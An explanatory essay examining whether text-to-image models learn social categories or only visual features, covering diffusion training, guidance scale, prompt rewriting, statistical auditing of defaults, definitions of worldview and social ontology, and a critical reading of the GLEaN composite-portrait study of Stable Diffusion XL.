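# Do text-to-image models hold a worldview? The evidence that they learn social categories and not only visual features

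## How an image generator fills in what the prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a computer system that makes a new picture from a written description, called the prompt. It learns to do this from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, many of them from the web. Advertisers, teachers, media companies and chatbot users use these models. OpenAI's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

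A prompt such as "a successful person" doesn't specify sex, age, clothing, room or expression, but an image of a person usually has to show something for each. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 50 images for that prompt from each of four recent models. Of the results, 62.8 per cent showed a man in a suit at an office desk, and 81.2 per cent showed a male figure. Some people think such results show that the models have learned something like a social ontology, a structured set of social categories that links how people look, where they are, who they are and what they feel. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, found an association that could be read this way. In portraits blended from many Stable Diffusion XL images of the same prompt, darker skin went with higher anger scores from an automatic face classifier.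 Sceptics answer that talk of an ontology credits the models with more than they represent. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this sort of result "attribute hallucination", the addition of properties nobody asked for, and its examples include a tall, tiered white wedding cake and a male doctor in a white coat.

### From noise to picture

Most of the generators that researchers can inspect are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, a program takes a captioned picture, mixes random noise into it, and feeds the spoiled picture to a neural network, the denoiser, whose task is to estimate the noise. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

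x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is pure noise, and ᾱ_t sets how much of the original survives at step t. The network also receives the caption, which a text encoder has turned into lists of numbers. After each batch of estimates the program adjusts the network a little to make the error smaller. When the noise is light, the picture itself gives most of the answer away. When the picture is nearly all noise, the caption is almost the only clue left, and the network can cut its error only by relying on what pictures with similar captions usually contain. The training makes no distinction between a visual regularity (grass is green) and a social one (people in suits stand in offices). Both reduce the error.

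Several newer systems use a variant, flow matching, in which the network estimates a direction from noise towards a picture. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it for two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, along with a change in how the denoiser handles text. In older denoisers the image side drew on a fixed encoding of the prompt, whereas in the newer ones text and image pass through the same layers and alter each other, which makes it harder to separate the contribution of the words from that of the part that makes the picture.

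The system starts from pure noise, and at each step the denoiser uses the encoded prompt to remove some of it, until a picture remains. Chen and colleagues write this as x = G_θ(p, z), where the image x depends on the prompt p, the random seed z and the network's parameters θ, which are fixed after training. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture.

### One image is one draw

A model has a conditional distribution, p(image | prompt), which for each prompt makes some images much likelier than others. A prompt for a nurse therefore has many possible images, and each generated image is one draw from the distribution. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open most of what the image must show. A default is what the model tends to show when the prompt leaves a matter open. Because a default is a tendency across many draws, a single image, however striking, is very weak evidence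 for it.

Defaults also vary in strength. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the prompt "an attractive person" from five somewhat older models. In every model, at least 99 per cent of the people looked young, but the share who looked female ranged from 65 to about 90 per cent across the models.

A percentage measured for one prompt in one model can be much less precise than its decimal places suggest. To work out how many images are needed to estimate a default, Rahman and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution looks like. For one prompt at one setting, the measured share lies within √(log(2/α) / 2N) of the true share with probability at least 1 − α, where N is the number of images. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 images give a margin of 19 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 740 images. This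 bound is conservative. For a share near 80 per cent, the usual textbook margin at 50 images is closer to 11 points, which is still wide.

The distribution also depends on the guidance scale, a setting outside the trained network. At each step the denoiser makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system multiplies the difference between them by a factor w. In idealised form, this means drawing from a distribution proportional to p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w. In a hypothetical model, half the pictures of people show women and half show men, and the prompt "a nurse" is four times as probable given a picture of a woman. At w = 1, this model produces four female nurses for every male one. The ratio rises to sixteen to one at w = 2 and sixty-four to one at w = 3, with no change to the network.

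Real samplers follow that formula only approximately, but they do lose variety. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as concentrating the output around its most common outcomes and suppressing rarer ones. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, found that strong guidance erodes overall variety in the early steps and fine variation in the late steps. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found that bias towards the majority demographic group grew with guidance in FLUX.2, a current open model. They also found that a debiased version of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 drifted off its target when the guidance scale changed. A statement about a model's default for "a nurse" is therefore incomplete without the guidance setting.

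### "A nurse", stage by stage

Researchers have tested image models with prompts about nurses since at least 2022, when Cho, Zala and Bansal used "a person who works as a nurse" in *DALL-EVAL*. Luo and colleagues give "a nurse" as an example of a neutral prompt that can yield only women. Microsoft's image model Lens is convenient for tracing such a prompt because the Microsoft Lens Team's *Lens* (2026) documents nearly every stage. A social regularity could enter at seven points in the process, but how much each contributes is a separate, empirical question.

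An image generator's defaults start with its training images. Lens learned from about 800 million, some of them synthetic, drawn from public and private collections. If the available photographs of nurses mostly show women in scrubs in bright corridors, the pattern exists before training starts. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that a simple linear fit on who appears beside which words in one large web dataset predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in models trained on it. Synthetic images could also pass on the defaults of whatever generator made them.

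Web captions tend to be short and are sometimes wrong, so Microsoft's team had GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, write new ones averaging 109 words. Any pattern in GPT-4.1's word choices then becomes part of the training data. If it wrote "nurse" for a woman in scrubs and "doctor" for a man in the same scrubs, the captions would link job to sex even if the set of photographs were balanced.

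Filtering decides which pictures stay. The Lens pipeline drops images that are small, blurred, badly lit, watermarked or sexually explicit, and also those that score below a threshold on an automatic measure of beauty. A stock portrait of a smiling nurse probably passes such tests more often than a phone snapshot from a night shift. Other developers filter much less. For MOSS-Image, an open system from MOSI.AI and two Shanghai universities, the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting a collection of about 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and AI-generated pictures, and then stopping. Captions mention remaining flaws such as watermarks and blur, on the reasoning that this preserves the real distribution of images better. (Some of the source collections had gone through filters of their own.)

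When someone types "a nurse", the denoiser in Lens receives the words only as numbers from its text encoder. Microsoft's team used OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS as the encoder and left it unchanged, so its numbers for "nurse" reflect the words that tend to appear around it in written text. Lens was trained only on English captions but also follows prompts in Chinese and French, so the link between the English and Chinese words for "nurse" must come from the encoder. A link between "nurse" and "she" could come from the encoder too.

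The denoiser learns which bodies, uniforms and rooms go with the numbers that the text encoder produces from the prompt. Chen and colleagues treat the denoiser as a possible source of bias separate from the text encoder, because one trained on a skewed set of pictures may favour the majority's appearance.

After the main training, Microsoft's team tuned Lens with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores. GPT-4.1 wrote 8,406 prompts on subjects that included occupations, and Lens made 24 images for each prompt used in tuning. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored every image against a checklist for that prompt, which included a general item on physical plausibility. If the scorer recognised one kind of nurse more readily than another, tuning would push Lens towards that kind, whatever the checklist was meant to measure.

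The seventh point is rewriting, which developers add last but which happens first when a user submits a prompt. By default, GPT-5.5 expands a vague request into a detailed one before Lens receives it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives examples of such expansions from other systems, in which "an advertising manager" is given a modern office, digital devices and a large window, and an accountant is given a view over a city skyline. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a research set-up in which the language model is told to "fill in the most likely choice" wherever the user left out something visually important. Once a rewritten prompt specifies a nurse's sex, age and smile, little about the person is left for the denoiser to fill in. Lens then produces the picture in 20 denoising steps at a guidance scale of 5.0.

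### The systems of late 2026

*Lens* calls prompt rewriting "standard practice", and OpenAI's products do it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the language model that handles the conversation automatically revises the prompt for the image tool. The guide gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt settles an ambiguity by putting the scarf on the otter, but it also adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. Developers can retrieve the revised text, so an auditor can see what the language model added. Some systems do more elaborate planning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about the request and can search the web before it produces the image. In MOSS-Image, GPT-6 turns a request of fewer than ten words into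 a full specification of content and layout.

OpenAI released its newest image generator, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared the previous version with Google's model, and neither won every test. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* also counts Seedream 5.0 Pro and Qwen Image 3.0 Pro among the leading proprietary models. The companies disclose little about how they build these models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, and describes the filtering in general terms, without amounts or proportions. Most research on how image generators work internally therefore uses open-weight models such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

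With a rewriter in front, the distribution has two stages:

p(image | prompt) = Σ_r p(r | prompt) · p(image | r)

where r runs over the possible rewritten prompts. If the language model writes "a young woman in blue scrubs" nine times in ten, and the image model follows the text, then at least nine nurses in ten will be young women, even if the image model on its own would have split evenly on "a nurse". A study that sends its prompts straight to an open-weight model and a study that types them into a chatbot may both report a default for "a nurse", but they have measured different things.

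### Reading attributes off the images

Researchers who compare thousands of images label them in three ways, all of which produce errors. Face classifiers assign a gender or an emotion score to a face. Visual question-answering models answer questions such as "the person looks like a male or a female?" Human raters label smaller samples, often to check the automated labels.

Tools that label images automatically can have high error rates. Cho and colleagues compared two automatic gender detectors on existing photographs and found that one was right 82 per cent of the time and the other 66 per cent. Luo and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf models on 1,000 generated images that ten people had labelled. The models' average accuracy across sex, race and age ranged from 65.5 to 85.5 per cent, and they were usually least accurate on age. Extra training on labelled faces raised the best model's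 accuracy to 97.9 per cent. Errors in machine descriptions of whole scenes are milder. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues checked 100 descriptions by hand and found that 83 captured the fine detail. The other 17 were valid but less specific, usually because they left out a minor object or described a street as "outdoors".

Perceived race is harder to measure because human raters disagree about it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Girrbach and colleagues found agreement of 0.638 between their classifier and the human raters, and 0.654 between the two raters.

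## What "worldview" and "social ontology" mean when said of a model

Counting labelled images can establish what a model shows by default, but the claim that a model has learned social categories is about how those defaults are connected. Ding and colleagues conclude from their portraits that bias in Stable Diffusion XL spans appearance, setting, social identity and emotion, so what the model learned is "perhaps closer to a social ontology than isolated visual markers". They define neither "social ontology" nor "isolated visual markers". They come closest when they remark that the training data holds a dense network of implicit cultural associations. In samples from LAION-2B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion models, they found nurses linked with dolls, firefighters and sexualised costumes.

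Ding and colleagues word this cautiously. They say "perhaps", and "closer to" makes only a comparison, so a model could be closer to having a social ontology than to having a stock of unconnected visual habits and still be far from having one. They add that their suggestion echoes an earlier one, that image models construct a form of worldview. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) made that earlier suggestion, and it does define "worldview".

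### Captured data and learned relations

The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey used "worldview" for the beliefs, values and concepts through which a person or group makes sense of the world. De Simone and colleagues extend the word to AI systems and give it two components. CAPTA are the information an agent receives. The term replaces "data" because data sound like things given, whereas somebody selected and captured these. For a person they are experiences, and for an image model they are pairs of pictures and captions. ARROWS are the relations that the agent learns from them. In the paper's notation:

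learn(CAPTA) → ARROWS

worldview = {CAPTA, ARROWS}

generate(worldview, context) → output

De Simone and colleagues think of a prompt as a context that can change how a model behaves without changing its worldview. In the same way, a person behaves more formally at a professional gathering than at dinner with friends but keeps the same outlook.

The scheme helps sort the ways people try to change a model's pictures. Adding photographs from neglected regions changes the CAPTA, a new training objective changes the ARROWS, and rewording the prompt changes only the context. Semantic guidance, which pushes the denoising towards a chosen concept such as "female", is harder to classify. De Simone and colleagues treat it as a temporary change to the ARROWS that gives the model a new worldview while it generates one picture, although its parameters stay the same.

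They hold that a worldview can't be observed directly, so they estimate it from the model's output. Their tool generates five images per prompt with Stable Diffusion and charts the apparent gender, race and age of the people in them. By the Hoeffding bound, five images give a group's share only to within about 61 percentage points either way, so the charts may be useful for starting a discussion but are very weak as measurements.

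Eighteen users of image generators tried the tool in interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. For eleven of them, mostly people from outside the West, the pictures conflicted with what they knew. A participant who grew up in Kenya asked for a female Maasai warrior herding cattle in Nairobi and found the warriors accurate, but expected a city skyline behind them instead of a savanna. Besides demographics, several people wanted to edit backgrounds, emotions, body types, wealth and clothing. The interviewers had asked everyone to estimate the model's worldview, so the fact that participants talked in those terms is not evidence that a model has one. The interviews do show that users notice when a model pairs a certain kind of person with a certain kind of place.

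The formal definition does not require the parts of a worldview to be connected. For an image model, the arrows are mappings from text to pictures, and the things within a picture need not depend on one another. Under this definition, a model that linked "nurse" separately to women, scrubs and corridors would have as much of a worldview as one that also linked the three to each other. The definition also omits beliefs and values, which were central for Dilthey. De Simone and colleagues themselves call worldviews "nebulous" and doubt that anyone can reduce them to a set of editable parameters.

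### A digit generator, a search engine and a census table

Much simpler systems also meet the definition, such as a small network that learns to draw handwritten digits from labelled scans. The scans are its CAPTA, the learned links between labels and pen strokes are its ARROWS, and the label "7" is the context. It even has defaults with a cultural source. If the scans came from the United States, the network will seldom draw the bar that many Europeans put through the stem of a 7.

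An image search engine also qualifies if its ranking is learned. It has a collection of pictures, learned links between words and pictures, and a query for context. It returns existing pictures instead of making new ones, but it can do the same job as a generator. *Do I look like a “cat.n.01” to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven image generators and one system that retrieved pictures from Wikimedia Commons on illustrating entries in WordNet, a database of English words. When human raters compared the results in pairs, the retrieval system came tenth of the twelve.

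A census table of occupation by sex is a harder case, because a table doesn't learn. But somebody chose its categories, and *Datasets Have Worldviews* (2022), an interactive essay from Google PAIR on which De Simone and colleagues build, locates the worldview in that choice. The essay labels one photograph of the Seattle skyline in two ways, once with words such as "building" and "tree", and once with "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal". A census form with two sexes and a fixed list of races likewise has a view of sex and race built into it before any data is collected. So does DiffusionWorldViewer, whose classifier sorts faces into two genders and seven races. A line of code can also turn the table into a generator, by looking up an occupation and drawing a sex at random in the recorded proportions. Calculating those proportions from the census returns is learning in a basic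 statistical sense, so the table and the code together satisfy De Simone and colleagues' definition.

The definition excludes a pocket calculator, or a drawing program whose author wrote every rule by hand, but it seems to include anything trained on data. De Simone and colleagues would probably accept this, since they describe data-driven technologies in general as learning worldviews, and the breadth isn't a problem for sorting editing methods. But under this definition, saying that a model has a worldview adds almost nothing to saying that it learned from a selection of data, and no experiment on its images could disprove the claim.

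Including the CAPTA in the definition creates another problem. Two models with the same design and parameters produce identical pictures from the same prompt, seed and settings, even if they were trained on different data. In that case, the definition gives them different worldviews, but the difference could never appear in an image.

### Ontology in computing and in philosophy

Saying that a model has a "social ontology" claims more than saying it has a "worldview", if "ontology" keeps one of its established meanings. In computer science, an ontology is a formal account of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's popularity in AI to Gruber, who wanted AI systems to share knowledge through a common vocabulary. In WordNet's hierarchy, a simple example, a husky is a working dog, and milk is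 both a beverage and a dairy product. A hospital ontology might state that every nurse is a health worker and that a ward is part of a hospital. Such statements support inference, and they hold for unusual nurses as well as typical ones.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested image models against a hierarchy of this kind. One of their measures scores whether a picture fits its own entry better than the neighbouring entries. A model can do well on it by drawing a cappuccino that nobody would mistake for an espresso, without representing that cappuccino is a kind of coffee.

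Sometimes the ontology is the researchers' own. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) builds a "cultural ontology" from existing surveys and theories of culture. It has 200 concepts, such as heaven, wedding and engineer, and eight dimensions, such as modern versus ancient. The researchers put the concepts into prompts and scored the resulting pictures on the dimensions. If prompts in one language give more "ancient" pictures than prompts in another, the pictures differ on the researchers' scale, but the model need not contain anything that corresponds to that scale.

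Philosophers use "social ontology" for the study of what social things are and how they come to exist. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, uses the example of a twenty-dollar bill, which works as money only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A knife, by contrast, cuts because of its physical structure. For Searle, a social fact is any fact that involves the shared attitudes of two or more agents, such as wolves hunting in a pack. Money, governments and marriages involve institutional facts, a narrower class that depends on assigned statuses and also, he argues, on language. Smith and Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality*, discuss his formula for these facts, "X counts as Y in context C", where Y carries rights, duties or powers that X lacks by nature. For example, a person counts as a registered nurse under the law of a particular country, and may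 therefore give certain medicines. This status doesn't depend on whether the person is wearing scrubs.

Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) defines social categories by position in a hierarchy. On her account, roughly, women are people whom others subordinate because of bodily features taken as signs of a female role in reproduction, and she defines races along similar lines. A model that pairs darker skin with low-status roles has learned a correlation that such a hierarchy produces in pictures. But co-occurrence alone can't express the main part of Haslanger's definition, which is that people are subordinated because of how others interpret their bodily features.

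Haghighi and colleagues use "ontologies" more loosely, to mean what a system allows people to think or talk about. They distinguish this from bias. Which landscape or drawing style a model tends to use for a tree is a question about values, while whether a tree includes its roots, or the fungi that connect it to other trees, is a question about ontology. When they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Telling it that the user came from Iran changed the style but not this conception of a tree. The paper offers these single pictures as illustrations. The question about ontology also applies to people. A model that always draws a nurse alone, with no patient or colleague, depicts the job as a kind of person and leaves out the relations with other people that are part of the job.

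Ontologies also differ from several more modest things a model might learn. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group, such as the idea that nurses are women, and it can consist of a single link. A prototype is a typical member of a category, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. A cultural schema is a shared set of expectations about a kind of situation, with slots and the things that usually fill them. The schema for a hospital visit has a patient, a bed and somebody in scrubs. Schemas link their parts, unlike isolated markers, but they describe what usually goes together rather than what makes somebody a nurse. If defaults in images turn out to depend on one another, "schema" will often be a more accurate word than "ontology".

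### A precedent in word embeddings

Sociologists were reading social categories off trained models before the current image generators existed. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, worked with word embeddings, which give every word a list of numbers, typically 300 or so, such that words from similar contexts get similar lists. To find a gender dimension, they took pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences:

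d = (1/|P|) · Σ (p₁ − p₂)

where P is the set of pairs and p₁ and p₂ are the lists for the two words in each. The cosine of the angle between another word's list and d then gives that word's position on the dimension. Hockey and boxing fell on the masculine side, softball and tennis on the feminine side. The same method gave dimensions for class and race.

As a check, 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, including foods, sports and occupations, on scales from 0 to 100. Their ratings correlated with the items' positions in an embedding trained on Google News at 0.88 for gender and 0.70 for race. The correlations for race were lower in embeddings trained on other texts, in one case only 0.17, and the correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60.

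This evidence has some of the relational structure that the word "ontology" suggests. Unrelated dimensions meet at about 90 degrees, so any other angle between gender and class indicates that the texts connect the two categories. Each word also has a position on several dimensions. Opera scored as white and upper-class, jazz as African American and upper-class, and hip hop as African American and working-class.

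Kozlowski and colleagues attribute this structure to the culture that produced the texts, and they use the embedding to study that culture, much as they would use a survey. Black musicians in Detroit helped to create techno, but both the embedding and the survey respondents placed the genre towards the white end. The embedding had captured what people associate with techno rather than its history. The researchers also chose the word pairs used to build the dimensions, and gender accounted for only 0.57 per cent of the variation among words in the Google News embedding. The method shows that information about gender can be recovered from the embedding, but not that the embedding is organised around gender.

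In *Playing Bias*, Foka (2026) attributes the meaning of generated images to the people who interpret them, and explicitly not to "intrinsic machine semantics". Her classroom game for art students scores observation, interpretation and hypothesis separately. A student earns one point for observing that a figure looks upward, two for interpreting the gaze as a sign of spiritual authority, and two for a testable hypothesis, such as that the model associates power with men. The gaze is visible in the picture, but the viewer interprets it as authority by drawing on a familiar artistic tradition. The hypothesis is about the model, and one picture can't settle it, so students also have to propose a further test, such as running the prompt again with only the gender changed.

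### Isolated features, defined

"Isolated visual markers" can have an exact meaning. Take two hypothetical models and one prompt, "a person at work". Each model shows men in 50 per cent of its images and offices in 50 per cent, so an audit that reported one attribute at a time would find them identical. The joint percentages are different:

| | Man, office | Man, elsewhere | Woman, office | Woman, elsewhere |
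|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In model A, knowing the person's sex tells you nothing about the place. In model B it tells you everything. Two attributes a and b are isolated, for a given prompt, when

P(a, b | prompt) = P(a | prompt) × P(b | prompt)

for every combination of their values. Model A satisfies this, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Model B has twice as many men in offices as the product allows.

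A common combination is therefore not enough to show dependence, because each of its parts may be common on its own. Of De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' images for "a successful person", 81.2 per cent showed a male figure and 62.8 per cent showed a man in a suit at an office desk. Independent features would produce the second figure if about 77 per cent of the images had a suit and an office desk, regardless of the person's sex. If every image showed a man, there would be no variation in sex with which to test for a link.

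Checking attributes in pairs can also miss dependence. Suppose a model's images show men and women equally often and offices and gardens equally often, with sex and place independent. Every man in an office and every woman in a garden smiles, and nobody else does. Half of each sex and half the people in each place smile, so every pair of attributes passes the test for isolation, even though sex and place together determine who smiles. A full test has to compare the frequency of each combination of all the attributes with the product of their separate frequencies.

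Fifty images are enough to tell model B from model A easily, but a weaker link would take more images to detect. If men in offices made up 30 per cent of the images instead of 25, while men and offices each still appeared in 50 per cent, a standard chi-square test would need about 200 images for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Association across prompts and within one prompt

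The definition of isolation holds the prompt fixed, but many studies compare different prompts, which can give different results. For example, a model might draw 90 per cent of bankers with a tie and 90 per cent with a smile, but only 10 per cent of prisoners with each. Suppose the tie and the smile are independent within each prompt, so that a banker without a tie smiles as often as a banker with one. If equal numbers of images from the two prompts are pooled, half of the people wear ties and half smile, but 41 per cent do both, compared with the 25 per cent expected under independence, so ties and smiles are strongly associated in the pooled images.

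The association arises because the prompt causes both attributes. The model could have learned one link from "banker" to ties and another from "banker" to smiles, with nothing connecting ties to smiles. Statisticians separate the two contributions with the law of total covariance:

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | prompt)] + Cov(E[A | prompt], E[B | prompt])

The first term on the right is the average association within prompts, and the second is the association between the prompts' averages. For the bankers and prisoners, the first is 0 and the second is 0.16. Ding and colleagues' correlation between skin tone and anger scores uses one blended portrait per prompt, so it reflects only the second term.

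An association between attributes across images from the same prompt is better evidence that the model links them, but it too can come from the prompt's wording. "A judge" can mean someone in a courtroom or at a dog show. If a model draws some of each, robes will tend to appear with wood panelling because the word is ambiguous. Prompt rewriting has the same effect. If a language model turns "a nurse" into "a young woman in a hospital ward" half the time and "an older man in a field hospital" the other half, the images will link sex, age and place even if the image model treats them as independent given the rewritten text. To study the image model, a researcher must also hold the rewritten prompt fixed.

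### Six premises

The argument from regularities in a model's images to the claim that the model holds a worldview has six steps. Each needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept the early steps but not the later ones.

1. Bare role prompts give systematic defaults. This needs many images per prompt, from several seeds, at stated guidance settings and with any rewriting switched off or recorded. The result should survive small changes of wording ("a nurse", "a photo of a nurse") and a change of labelling tool.

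2. The defaults come as combinations. Researchers have to describe whole images, including the person, clothing, activity, objects and place, and show that certain combinations keep recurring. A list of separate percentages can't do this. The premise can still be true of a model whose features are all isolated, provided that its defaults are strong.

3. The parts depend on one another. The evidence would be combinations that occur more often within a single prompt than the separate shares predict, or counterfactual prompts in which a change to one attribute also moves others that the prompt leaves open. If "a male nurse" gives different rooms and expressions from "a female nurse", sex and setting are connected somewhere in the system. The connection may still run through the words, because captions with the phrase "male nurse" may come from different sorts of photographs.

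4. Internal states carry the dependence. In one sense this follows automatically, since a model computes every picture from its internal states. The interesting claim is that some identifiable state does the work and that the model uses it again for different prompts. Finding a pattern from which a researcher can predict sex or occupation isn't enough, because the model may make no use of that pattern. An internal intervention has to change the state during generation and shift the linked attributes in the expected direction, while a control change of similar size does not.

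5. Those states track social categories and not wording. A state that stands for nurses should respond to "nurse", to the same word in other languages, and to a description of somebody who checks patients' blood pressure on a ward. It should stay quiet for "nurse shark". It should also cope with nurses who look nothing like the default, which separates a category from a prototype. Evidence for an ontology in the computing sense would have to include relations as well, such as who treats whom and who works for whom. For Searle's sense, the model would also have to represent status and the powers that come with it.

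6. A system like this has a worldview of its own. On De Simone and colleagues' definition this is true of any trained model, and none of the other premises is needed. A stronger sense would require a conception of society that stays fairly stable when prompts and settings change, and a reason to attribute it to the model and not to the culture behind the training data, as Kozlowski and colleagues do with word embeddings, or to the people who interpret the pictures, as Foka does. If "worldview" keeps Dilthey's beliefs and values, it would also require that a model can have beliefs, which no count of images can establish.

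## The composite-portrait study behind the claim

Ding and colleagues based their remark about a social ontology on 40 composite faces. Each face blends more than 1,000 images of a single role, such as a nurse or a felon, made by Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open-weight model from 2023. The study is relevant mainly to the first premise, that prompts that name only a role produce systematic defaults.

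They designed their method, GLEaN, for the public. They argue that only specialists understand most measures of bias in image models, whereas anyone can look at a face. The method needs only the pictures a model produces, so it works on closed systems. In a test with 291 people in the United States, the portraits conveyed the biases about as well as a table of figures and took a third less time to view. The test measured how well the portraits communicate bias, not what the model represents.

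### Making the portraits

Each of the 40 prompts names only a role, such as "a judge", "a refugee" or "a street vendor". Ding and colleagues gave the prompts to SDXL without having a language model rewrite them, and used 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 8.0 throughout. SDXL's default depictions of these roles might be less pronounced at a lower guidance scale.

A face-tracking program then placed 468 points on each face. The pipeline discarded pictures without a detectable face or with the head turned or tilted too far. For example, it rejected a picture if the tip of the nose was off-centre between the eyes by more than 4 per cent of the picture's width. It rotated and scaled the remaining pictures until the eyes were level, 120 pixels apart and in the same place on a square canvas. SDXL had drawn so many receptionists as clip art that the researchers also removed the non-photographic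 pictures of them, by hand or by filter, before blending the rest.

The blending takes the median at each point of the canvas separately:

M(i, j, c) = median of x₁(i, j, c), …, x_N(i, j, c)

where x_n(i, j, c) is the strength of colour c at position (i, j) in picture n. Ding and colleagues preferred the median to the mean because a few odd pictures barely affect it, which gives a sharper face.

Software then labelled each finished portrait. For skin tone, it took the median colour of the facial skin, excluding the eyes, lips and nose, and matched it to the nearest reference colour on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). For gender and emotion, the paper's main text names OpenFace, but its supplement names DeepFace. The toolkit summary in *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) lists facial landmarks, muscle movements, gaze and emotion among OpenFace's functions,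 but not gender, so DeepFace probably supplied at least the gender labels.

### Men by default

Only six of the 40 portraits appear to show women: the nurse, the pharmacist, the receptionist, the social worker, the orphan and the elite. Ding and colleagues conclude that SDXL shows men by default and women mostly in stereotypically feminine jobs.

Counting portraits exaggerates the male default, because a blended face can have only one gender label. The researchers also labelled the individual pictures using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a man" or "a female face". Women made up 43 per cent of the activists in these pictures, but the blended portrait shows a man. Across the 40 prompts, women appear in an average of 24 per cent of the pictures and in 15 per cent of the portraits.

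For two roles, the portrait does not match the majority gender. CLIP labelled 58 per cent of the volunteers and 56 per cent of the welfare recipients as women, yet both portraits were classified as men. The blending may have favoured male features, or the two classifiers may disagree. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepFace on 40,000 generated faces whose gender was specified in the prompt. DeepFace was right 81 per cent of the time, while another classifier, FairFace, was right 99 per cent of the time.

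The separate pictures support the premise and are better evidence for it than the portraits. Women made up 94.6 per cent of the nurses and 94.1 per cent of the receptionists, but only 2.8 per cent of the janitors and 1.7 per cent of the gang members. With 1,000 pictures per prompt, the Hoeffding bound gives a margin of just over 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't plausibly explain these gaps. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, labelled SDXL's faces with their own classifier and also found that the vast majority were White men. Some of the biases were weaker in the model's training data, which suggests that SDXL amplifies them.

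### Skin tone and the five groups

Ding and colleagues sorted the roles into five groups: white-collar, blue-collar, marginalised, criminal and benevolent. The marginalised and criminal portraits had significantly darker skin than the others, and the white-collar portraits had significantly lighter skin. To estimate how much of the variation goes with the groups, the researchers used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the portraits from lightest to darkest and compares the groups' average ranks. With k groups and n portraits, the usual formula turns the test statistic H into a share of the variance in ranks:

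η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

The published tones give H = 24.5, so η² = (24.5 − 4) / 35 = 0.59, which matches the paper's 59 per cent.

This figure depends on groups that the researchers drew up themselves. Nurses and receptionists count as white-collar, alongside capitalists and trust-funders. Pastors, philanthropists and social workers fitted both the white-collar and the benevolent group, and the researchers counted them as benevolent for this test. But the exact boundaries matter little, because almost all of the pattern comes from SDXL giving darker skin to the twelve criminal and marginalised roles than to the other 28. When the roles are split into just those two groups, η² is still 0.55.

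The result also holds without blending. The separate pictures had an average tone of 8.1 for criminal roles, 7.7 for marginalised roles and 5.9 for white-collar roles, all within about a tenth of a step of the averages for the blended portraits.

The order of the skin tones is more reliable than the measured values. No portrait came out lighter than step 5 on a ten-step scale, which is odd for a model whose faces mostly look White. Shadows and moody lighting may have made the readings darker. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, point out that uneven lighting limits how well skin tone can be measured from ordinary photographs. If SDXL puts prisoners in dim cells and doctors in bright clinics, the same skin will measure darker on a prisoner, and lighting could account for some of the difference between the groups.

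### Does anger follow skin tone or role?

Gender and skin-tone defaults were familiar from earlier research. What Ding and colleagues present as new evidence is the link between skin tone and emotion, from which they infer that image models encode affective stereotypes as well as physical and demographic ones. Darker portraits had higher anger scores, with a p-value below 0.001. They also tended to have lower happiness scores, but that result, at p = 0.027, missed the researchers' threshold. (It would pass the common cut-off of 0.05, though not the 0.01 that they used in the viewer study.)

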